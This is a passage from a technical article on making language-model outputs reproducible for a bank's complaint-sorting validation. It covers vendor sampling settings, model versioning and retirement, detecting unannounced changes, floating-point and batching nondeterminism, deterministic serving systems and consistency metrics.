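Many current hosted models no longer allow the settings that much of the older advice on reproducibility relies on, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. According to Anthropic's *API versions*, the version of its interface released on October 21, 2026 returns an error if a request to any Claude model includes temperature, top-p or top-k. Under earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default for these settings, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A bank can still set the temperature on a few older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, by staying on an earlier version of the interface. Anthropic recommends leaving these settings out and guiding the model through the prompt instead. A clearer prompt can make one answer much more likely, but the model still samples its answer at random.

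OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023 but never promised complete repeatability. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023), now archived, offered "(mostly) consistent outputs" on two models. Each response also came with a fingerprint code, and a different code meant that changes to OpenAI's systems might have altered the output. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the same interface, warns that support for settings can differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. A validator therefore has to check the exact model rather than rely on a general statement about OpenAI.

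Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini models described repeating output with a fixed seed as a best effort, with no guarantee of identical results. Its guide to Gemini 3 advised leaving the temperature at its default of 1. A bank that uses Gemini 4 should recheck both points, because vendors have changed these rules between model generations.

If a setting is unavailable, the validator should record that and measure the variation by running each complaint several times. The bank can also reduce the variation by running the model several times and taking the majority answer, but the voting then becomes part of the system under test. Voting helps less with close calls. If a single run returns "escalate" 64% of the time, the majority of three independent runs returns it 70% of the time, at three times the cost. The bank could also switch to an older model that still accepts a temperature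 setting, but only as a short-term solution if the vendor is about to retire that model.

### When the records and the request disagree

Even if a model accepts a setting, the bank's records may not show what the vendor received. In Khatchadourian's study, the logs for two Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, but the program had left temperature out of the request. The results for those models therefore reflect Anthropic's default temperature. Anyone who read only the logs would have attributed the variation between runs to greedy decoding.

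Intermediaries can cause the same problem. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many vendors' models. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the gateway ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that model. A bank using the gateway could request a temperature of zero, get a normal reply instead of an error message, and record a setting that had no effect.

Leaving a setting out is risky too, because defaults differ between models. Anthropic sets the default reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does, to "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" on Claude Fable 5.2. If the bank switches between them without specifying the effort, its requests still work, and the change shows only in the cost, speed and results. Customers can also turn on a fallback, which sends requests that Fable 5.2's safety filters block to an older model. A complaint about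 a hacked account might conceivably trigger such a filter, and the bank would then be testing two models under one name.

The bank can record the settings it actually sends by saving each request as it leaves its systems, instead of copying them from a configuration file. The saved request won't show whether a gateway changes the settings afterwards, but an experiment might. The validator can take one borderline complaint, which the model could answer either of two ways, and send it 50 times at the lowest permitted temperature and 50 times at the highest. If the split between the two answers is about the same at both temperatures, the temperature setting is probably not reaching the model.

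### Version names and retirement dates

A manifest should identify one fixed version of the model rather than an alias, which is a name that the vendor can later point to a different version. An alias can look just like a fixed version's name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" pointed to the latest dated version of that model, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, and Anthropic dropped the dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation. A validator who rejects every undated name would therefore reject some valid ones, and the only way to be sure is to look up the vendor's rule.

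Fixed versions don't stay available for long. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30, fourteen months after the date in the model's ID. Anthropic had retired the two Claude models in Khatchadourian's study by June 15, 2026, so nobody can repeat those runs through Anthropic's own interface. Claude Fable 5.2 should be available until at least November 9, 2027.

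OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialized variants and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. A bank should treat the six months as a guide, because OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, only three months later. Versions that customers have fine-tuned are shut down along with the model they are based on. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and a bank that expects to need a rerun should ask about this option before it signs the contract.

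The retirement date can also depend on which platform runs the model. Google Cloud lists Claude Fable 5 for retirement no sooner than June 8, 2027, one day before Anthropic's own earliest date. That difference is trivial, but partner platforms set their own schedules, so the manifest should record the platform as well as the model.

For the complaints bank, 60 days is not much time to choose a replacement, rerun the 1,000 complaints, have someone independent review the results and get approval. The bank should keep a tested second model ready and record the retirement date in its model inventory, where the people who plan validations will see it.

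### Downloading the model instead

Some developers publish their models' weights (parameters), so a bank can download a model and run it on its own machines. The bank can then keep the file indefinitely, choose the temperature and seed, and decide when to update the software. Khatchadourian and Franco preferred open models because they could examine how the software handled the seed and selected tokens. Anyone who may have to repeat a test two years later therefore has a strong reason to download the model.

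Running a model locally still takes some care. One of the local models in Khatchadourian's records has a name ending in "latest", which does not identify a fixed set of weights, so the manifest should contain the digest of the model file. Khatchadourian also warns that setting a seed does not guarantee that a local system will repeat its output exactly. The bank also has to run the system itself and find the faults that a vendor's engineers would otherwise look for.

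Banks sometimes combine the two approaches by testing a downloaded copy of an open model and then paying a host to run that model in production. The test is good evidence only if the host runs the same model in the same way. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared samples of text from 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models with samples generated from Meta's published weights. The output of 11 services differed by more than chance would explain. A host might, for example, have compressed the weights to save money, which can alter the answers slightly.

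### Detecting an unannounced change

With a closed model, the bank has no published weights to compare against, and a fixed model ID doesn't guarantee that the whole system stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights behind an ID constant, but it may change the systems around them, including the safety filters and the software that picks tokens. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, from November 3, 2026, text from several models already in use, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets Anthropic estimate whether Claude wrote a passage. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the software now chooses between suitable tokens using a secret key and the preceding few words instead of an ordinary random number. Anthropic found no effect on quality in its tests. It announced the change, but a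 bank that checked only the model ID would have missed it.

The simplest way to notice a change in the model is to send it the same probe prompts every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. If the model's answers already vary between runs, one different answer is weak evidence of a change, and the bank has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the model used to escalate a borderline complaint in 64% of runs and now does so in 40%. With 100 runs before and 100 after, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a change. With 20 runs before and 20 after, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in eight.

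For longer answers, Gao and colleagues used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a function $k$ that scores how similar two answers are. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the old sample, and $y$ and $y'$ are from the new one, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

where $E$ means the average over pairs. If nothing has changed, answers from different samples resemble each other as much as answers from the same sample do, and the result is close to zero. For the borderline complaint, let $k$ be 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise. Two old answers match 53.9% of the time, two new ones 52%, and an old and a new one 47.2%, so the result is 0.539 + 0.520 − 0.944 = 0.115. The tester then works out how often chance would produce a value this large. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the researchers' test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations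 they tried, power being the probability of detecting a change that is really there.

Later researchers have looked for cheaper and more sensitive tests. Chauvin and colleagues, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), requested a single token at a time and tracked the probabilities the vendor reported for it. They could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The added sensitivity makes sense, because a fall in the probability of "escalate" from 62% to 58% is visible in the reported figure long before it is visible in a count of answers. But the method requires the vendor to report the probabilities, and many don't. Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that tests based on text alone work poorly when a provider substitutes a compressed version of the model, or uses the substitute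 for only some requests.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin and colleagues proposed a way to detect model changes without reported probabilities. They look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, because even a slight change to the model then alters which one it produces. The complaints bank already has about thirty such prompts, the complaints on which its model's answer varies. These would make better probes than the obvious cases, though the bank should also include some serious complaints.

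Three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 show how hard detection can be. On August 5, Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. A routine change on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. A faulty configuration introduced on August 25 caused some models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third fault, in the software that selects tokens, could drop the most probable token. Whether this happened depended on how many requests the system was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

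Suppose the complaints bank had sent its 1,000 complaints to Sonnet 4 in mid-August. About eight would have gone to the wrong servers, and even if the model had got all eight wrong, measured accuracy would have dropped by less than one percentage point. If the bank had sent them during the worst hour, about 160 would have gone to the wrong servers. If accuracy on those had fallen from 93% to 80%, overall accuracy would have been about 91%, and the model would still have passed.

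Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake later in its reply. A sorter that writes only a label can't recover this way. Users started complaining in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late in the month. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, it announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes.

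Daily probes might have warned the bank earlier, particularly about the stray characters, which a strict parser would have reported as invalid answers. But the bank would have had to send the probes by the same route as its real complaints. Amazon's platform had no stray characters, and misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so probes sent through Amazon would have revealed almost nothing about complaints sent directly to Anthropic. Spreading the probes across the day would also have helped, since the misrouting was far worse in some hours than in others. If the probes reveal a change, the bank has to decide how much of the validation to repeat.

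## Why the same settings can still give different answers

Before a bank treats a different answer as evidence that the vendor has changed something, it needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Some of that variation comes from random sampling. Answers can also vary under greedy decoding, which doesn't use random sampling, because of the way computers add numbers.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

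A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, it gets 1.004 at each step and rounds it to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

A language model computes a vast number of such sums to score each token. Other customers' requests are not part of these sums, but they can change the order of addition. A server processes many requests at once, as a batch, to keep its chips busy. These chips are usually graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If that row is the only one in the batch, one group of cores computes a + b while another computes c + d, and the software then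 adds the two results. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work to give each group whole rows, so a single group adds a, b, c and d in order.

The variation depends on how busy the server is, because the server processes requests from different customers together in batches. Many engineers had blamed chance differences in which core finishes first, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that this is not the main cause. It describes multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and getting exactly the same result each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also repeat its calculations, but a customer can't control what other people send. If a validator does five runs in a row on a Sunday night, they may meet similar batches and agree more often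 than five runs spread over a working week.

The rounding usually changes only the last digits of a score, and the answer stays the same. The answer can change when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run with the same model and question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

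Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a prompt commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first differing token, most pairs diverged almost immediately.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran the same texts through a small model one at a time and in batches of 32, using a common 16-bit number format. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. At every one of those steps, the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, equivalent to a split of at most about 51% to 49% between the two tokens. In the earlier complaint, the model gave "escalate" 62% and "do not escalate" 35%, a score gap of about 0.57. Rounding alone would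 therefore rarely change the answer to that complaint, although random sampling often does.

A flip rate of 0.19% matters much more in a long answer. If flips occurred independently at that rate, a three-token label would have about a 0.6% chance of containing one, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning about an 85% chance. A sorter that reasons before it answers is therefore much more likely to have a flip in its output than one that writes only a label, although many flips won't affect its decision.

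### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 saying Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight saying "New York City". Both are true, so this difference in wording did not add an error.

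Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions, which give a request bit-for-bit the same result whichever other requests the server processes with it. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since removing the suspected cause removed the variation. But the company used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is a poor guide to how much a complaint sorter would vary.

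*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. It used SGLang, a free program for running language models on a server, with its standard settings and greedy decoding. The text changed with the load on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. Each model's accuracy varied by at most 0.3 percentage points, because about as many answers became wrong as became right.

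If the complaints model behaved the same way, its decision would change on about 12 to 25 of the 1,000 test complaints, but its measured accuracy would be nearly the same each time. A second team could then reproduce the 93% accuracy without reproducing the decision on a particular customer's letter. This matters if the customer later asks the bank to explain the decision.

A test can also miss the variation by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that for one model, batches of eight changed the gap between the leading scores at about 54% of steps when the texts were 384 tokens long. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect, because the software happened to add numbers in the same order at that length. A validator should therefore test with real complaints of varying lengths rather than pad them all to the same length.

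### Number formats and different machines

The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. Models commonly run in BF16 or FP16, which use 16 bits per number, while FP32 uses 32. BF16 has seven bits for the binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 has ten and FP32 has 23. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer starts with 1, each small number is less than half the gap to the next number, so the total rounds back to 1. If it adds the small numbers first, they come to 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, and the total rounds up to 1.0078125. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

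To see how this affects test scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four open models of seven or eight billion parameters under greedy decoding. They used two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32, for 12 combinations in all. For each number format, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations.

The most striking result was for a reasoning model tested on 30 competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. But with only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16, 1.12 in FP16 and 0.12 in FP32. Across all four models, the BF16 standard deviation on this larger test ranged from 0.83 to 1.59 points.

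For a bank with 1,000 test complaints, the larger test is the better guide. A one-point spread hardly matters if the model scores 93% and needs 90% to pass. If it scores 90.5%, it could pass on one set of machines and fail on another, and the bank couldn't tell from the settings alone.

Running in FP32 removed nearly all of this variation but roughly doubled memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer LayerCast as an alternative, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. The researchers recommend FP32 for anyone who relies on a single run with greedy decoding. When there is enough computing power, they recommend using random sampling over several runs and reporting the average with its margin of error. A bank using a hosted model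 generally can't choose the number format, so repeated runs are its practical option.

Switching between the two 16-bit formats can also change the answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models and prompts on the same hardware in BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs within each format were identical, but 49% to 100% of answers differed between formats, depending on the model and task. A bank could therefore test a downloaded model in FP16, get identical answers every time, and still fail to match the answers from a host that runs it in BF16.

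Similar accuracy can hide these differences. One of the models in that study got 27 of 100 mathematics problems right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, yet 19 problems were right in one format and wrong in the other. A stronger model, with 66% accuracy, had only two such reversals. The complaints model is even more accurate, so it may also have few reversals, but the bank should count them.

Du and colleagues also tried a partial fix, in which the software recalculated the final scores in FP32 when the two leading tokens were nearly tied. For one small model, this raised the share of identical answers from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight and above, so the method is of little use on a busy server.

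### Making a server repeat itself

The direct remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, as Thinking Machines Lab did. This is somewhat slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. In the company's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. SGLang soon adopted the approach, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes, and so did vLLM, another widely used free server program. Both now offer it as an optional mode.

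Several research groups have since tried to make answers repeatable with less slowdown. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, first writes the answer in the normal, fast way. It then recalculates the tokens in groups of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token doesn't match, it discards that token and everything after it, then continues from the last token that matched. The server releases only tokens that pass this check, and it can skip the check for customers who don't need exact repetition.

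That choice is the main advantage of LLM-42. In one test, an ordinary server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed exact repetition, SGLang's older deterministic mode slowed all of them, cutting the total to about 415 tokens per second, a loss that Gond and colleagues put at 56%. LLM-42 ran at 911 tokens per second, avoiding nearly all of that loss.

The comparison changes when every request needs exact repetition, as when a bank reruns its 1,000 complaints. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight such workloads, but Zhao and colleagues later found it slower than a batch-invariant server. They point out that with 256 requests running and a check every 64 tokens, an average of four requests need checking at each step.

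Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in a batch padded with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256, so that the software always divides the work in the same way. CoRun handled 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works best when the batch is nearly full, as it would be during a test of 1,000 complaints. With a single request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than vLLM's mode, which makes it a poor choice for complaints that arrive one at a time.

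Detent, a system built by Xin and colleagues, stops the server from switching between calculation methods as the batch changes. Many fast methods are already batch-invariant if used consistently, so Detent identifies the few values that cause the switching and holds them constant. Its speed depends on tuning it in advance for the expected traffic, and one model took up to 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic.

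The published speed figures come from different models, machines and measures, so only figures within the same test are comparable. In each row below, the researchers tested all the systems on the same task:

| Test | Standard server | Older deterministic mode | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues: 11 requests, one needing exact repetition | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second | LLM-42: 911 tokens per second |
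| Zhao and colleagues: writing one token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds | CoRun: 32.6 milliseconds |
| Xin and colleagues: small model on one GPU, typical response time | 1 | 1.39–1.49 times as long | Detent: 1.04–1.05 times as long |
| Xin and colleagues: two larger models on four GPUs, time per token | 1 | 1.67–10.3 times as long | Detent: 1.04–1.17 times as long |

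The most extreme ratios in the last row came from runs in which requests arrived faster than the older modes could handle, so the queue kept growing. When Xin and colleagues kept each system within its capacity, the older modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent on two of the workloads. Each new system's designers ran the tests in which it did well. A bank should time the systems on its own complaints before it relies on any of these figures, particularly as the older modes are improving. SGLang's deterministic mode was 1.76 times as fast in the version Xin and colleagues used as in the one LLM-42's designers used.

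### Checking that a deterministic mode is deterministic

Turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee exact repetition. Besides changing the batch, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request, and either can change the order of addition. All the bank's prompts begin with the same instructions, so the server would probably process those once and reuse the results for the next complaint.

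*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a formal definition of determinism that covers the whole server. Under a fixed model and setup, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling must produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both answers reach. The paper reports tests of two deterministic configurations each of vLLM and SGLang. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four produced matching scores in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change a token, but it means the deterministic mode can't guarantee exact repetition for that model.

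In its designers' own tests, the Vosti server gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The designers also used computer-checked proofs to show that batching, splitting and stored calculations can't alter the scores. The proofs depend on the GPU and the software that translates code for it working correctly. Qin and colleagues stress that such proofs provide no evidence about accuracy. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones.

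A bank can run a simpler version of these tests. It could send its thirty or so borderline complaints one at a time, then among a few hundred others, and then again once the server has stored the shared instructions. It should compare the probabilities as well as the labels, since two runs can give the same label with different probabilities. If the bank samples with a fixed seed, the other requests should use a mixture of settings, because Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p.

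### Training a model to avoid close calls

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to make the model itself less sensitive, so that the server could run at full speed. They fine-tuned it with a penalty for near-ties:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\right)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss for predicting the wrong token, and $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest scores. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is zero when the two scores are at least $m$ apart and grows as the gap shrinks below $m$. The researchers set $m$ at twice the size of an unusually large rounding effect, because rounding can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest.

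Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced the number of flipped tokens by 35%, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy on mathematics problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. A milder penalty lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance, but it reduced flips by only about 10%.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the remaining flips occurred at gaps as wide as before. Fine-tuning made near-ties less common, but they could still flip the model's answer, and the benefit did not carry over to other kinds of text. They trained only models with fewer than half a billion parameters, so the effect on a large model is unknown. If the complaints model lost the same 2.9 points, its accuracy would fall from 93% to 90.1%, which would use up almost all of the bank's margin, and its answers would still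 vary.

### What each kind of hosting allows

The bank's options depend mainly on who runs the server. Answers from hosted interfaces vary even at temperature zero, according to Thinking Machines Lab, and many current models no longer accept a temperature setting. If the bank rents GPUs and loads downloaded weights, it controls the software. If it owns the machines, it also decides when to replace them, which matters because none of these systems is guaranteed to give identical results after a change of hardware or software version.

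| Where the model runs | Exact repetition available | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's hosted interface | Usually none, because the bank can't control the batch, number format or hardware | Save every reply, run each test complaint several times and report the variation |
| Rented GPUs with downloaded weights | Bit-for-bit repetition within one fixed setup, if the deterministic mode passes tests with the chosen model | Record the GPU type and number, number format and software version, and get the same GPUs for any rerun |
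| Bank's own servers | The same, for as long as the bank keeps the setup unchanged | Keep a copy of the software and weights, and a working set of the original GPUs, until nobody needs to repeat the test |

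## Measuring how often the answers repeat

A validator who tests repeatability has to decide how many times to run each test complaint, what counts as the same answer and how much variation to accept. The same set of runs can look almost perfectly repeatable or barely repeatable, depending on what the validator compares.

### What counts as the same answer

The strictest comparison uses the exact text. Khatchadourian and Franco measure the gap between two texts, $s_1$ and $s_2$, with normalized edit distance:

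$$d(s_1, s_2) = \frac{\text{ED}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

ED is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a text. Turning "escalate" into "do not escalate" takes seven insertions, and the longer text has 15 characters, so the distance is 7/15, or 0.47. Turning "refund $1,000" into "refund $9,000" takes one substitution in 13 characters, so the distance is just 0.08, even though the refund is $8,000 larger. Texts separated by a small distance can therefore differ greatly in meaning. Khatchadourian and Franco count two outputs as the same only if the distance is zero.

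For summaries and reports, the validator can compare facts instead of wording. Khatchadourian and Franco record "factual drift" when two outputs cite different sources or a number differs by more than 5%, a tolerance they take from accounting practice. A bank that extracts disputed amounts from complaints would probably want the numbers to match exactly.

The complaints bank cares most about the final decision, so measuring how often it repeats requires a rule for turning each reply into a label. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026), by two risk specialists at a Spanish bank and a Spanish insurer, shows how much results can differ between labels and full texts. They asked a model 50 times to name the best music album in 20 words. At the lowest temperature they tried, the replies included 23 different texts but all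 named the same album.

The rule for extracting an answer from a reply can also affect whether the model is scored as correct. In another test, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the model to classify a medium-risk borrower. With one wording of the question, some replies began with "High risk" and then changed to the correct category. A parser that reads the first label would count those replies as errors, while a person who reads the whole reply would score that wording 100% correct.

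If the system uses tools, the validator can also compare which tools it called, the order of the calls, the inputs or the results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies edit distance to the list of actions, treating each call as one character. This method would suit a case from Khatchadourian, in which an AI agent investigated an invented trade with a negative price. The first run looked up the error, checked past fixes twice, checked reference data and then called a person. The other two runs looked up the error, checked reference data and checked past fixes three times.

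Turning the first list into either of the others takes three edits out of five, a distance of 0.6. The second and third lists are identical, so their distance is 0 and the average over the three pairs is 0.4. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the average from 1, which gives a consistency of 0.6. The missing call to a person counts the same as any other edit, so the validator still has to read the lists.

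### Turning repeated runs into a score

Case unanimity is the share of test cases on which every repeated run agreed. If $Q$ is the set of cases and $d_{qi}$ is the decision on case $q$ in run $i$, then

$$U = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\{d_{q1} = d_{q2} = \dots = d_{qk}\}$$

where the bold 1 counts as one if all $k$ decisions match and zero if they don't. If all the runs agree on 970 of the bank's 1,000 complaints, case unanimity is 97%.

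Other agreement scores can give different results for the same runs. Suppose the model answers "escalate" in nine of ten runs on one complaint. That complaint contributes zero to case unanimity, but the share of runs that gave the most common answer is 0.9, and the share of matching pairs of runs is 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues use $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded, which gives 0.64. A report that gives only "90% consistent" is therefore hard to interpret, and a second team could not check it.

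Case unanimity also falls as the number of runs rises, even if the model stays the same. If one answer comes up 90% of the time and the other 10%, the probability that $k$ independent runs all agree is $0.9^k + 0.1^k$. For three runs this is 0.729 + 0.001, or 73%. The table compares this with the thirty borderline complaints at the bank, supposing that the model gives its usual answer to each of them 64% of the time:

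| Runs per complaint | Chance that all runs agree, 90/10 split | Borderline complaints that show a change, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 14 |
| 3 | 73% | 21 |
| 5 | 59% | 27 |
| 8 | 43% | 29 |

With three runs, about nine of the thirty borderline complaints would look stable. These figures assume that the runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for AI agents, warns that they often aren't, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that a customer can't verify independence through a vendor's interface. This is another reason to spread the runs over several days.

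### How many runs are enough

Even when no run changes, the validator can put a limit on the rate of change. If the true rate is $r$, the probability of seeing no change in $n$ independent replays is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is about 1% after 300 replays without a change, 17% after 16, and 63% after three. Three matching answers are therefore very little evidence that the model's answer to a single complaint is repeatable.

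The 1% bound's meaning depends on which complaints make up the 300 replays. If the bank replays one complaint 300 times, the bound applies only to that complaint. If it replays 100 serious complaints three times each, the bound applies to the average over those 100. For serious complaints the bank hasn't received yet, the sample is 100 complaints rather than 300 replays, so the bound rises to about 3%.

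The right number of runs depends on how rare a failure the bank needs to detect. If the model marks a report of a stolen pension "do not escalate" 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 64% chance of showing this error at least once, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino conclude that no single sample size suits every task. When they increased their runs of one question from 50 to 300, the number of different answers rose from seven to eleven, though the common answers kept roughly the same shares.

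*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes would do more harm. The complaints bank could run every complaint three times, then run the 100 serious ones, and any others whose answers changed, another 57 times. That takes about 10,000 requests, compared with 60,000 for running every complaint 60 times.

There is no agreed standard for how much variation is acceptable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately. Both are good advice. A validator who has already seen 96% unanimity will be tempted to set the minimum at 95%, and a combined score could hide unstable decisions on serious complaints behind stable decisions on routine ones.

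### Do smaller models repeat themselves more?

In November 2025, Khatchadourian and Franco published a test of five models on three tasks: answering questions from banks' annual reports, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each model 16 times on each task at each of two temperatures, zero and 0.2, for a total of 480 runs.

At a temperature of zero, the two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Granite 3 8B, produced identical output every time. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 12.5% on every task, equivalent to two runs in 16. The 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 36.0% for that score and 80.6% to 100% for the perfect scores. On the annual reports, Llama 3.3 70B scored 75% and Mistral Medium scored 56%, but both repeated their database queries perfectly.

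Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less consistent and that banks should use models of seven or eight billion parameters for regulated work. Their evidence shows that the systems differed by more than chance, but it doesn't show that size was the reason, because the models also differed in design, training and the way they ran. Qwen ran on a local program, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. The choice of host can't be the whole explanation, because Granite scored 100% on IBM's service. But a host may use different software settings and numbers of GPUs for different models.

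GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers, which gives rounding errors more opportunities to change the text. Its scores were no lower at temperature 0.2 than at zero. With so few runs this could be chance, but the temperature setting may have had little effect.

The best evidence against the claim is the Thinking Machines Lab experiment. After the lab changed the software around a model with 235 billion parameters, the model gave 1,000 identical answers, so a large model can repeat its answers exactly.

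Small models can also be inconsistent. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents data sets of simulated investment returns and asked whether the returns could be forecast better than by using the historical average. Liu ran the agents three times on 40 of the data sets. With Qwen3-32B, a small model that ran locally, all three conclusions matched on 45% of the data sets without a real signal and 15% of those with one. With Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures ranged from 70% to 85%. These models are probably much larger, though their developers don't publish their sizes.

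Liu's systems also differed in ways other than size, so the comparison doesn't prove that larger models repeat their answers more consistently. A fair test would run several sizes from one model family on the same software, with the same number format, server load and answer length. A bank choosing between two models should measure how often each repeats its answers on the bank's own complaints, and ignore their size.

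### Consistency on accounting and finance tasks

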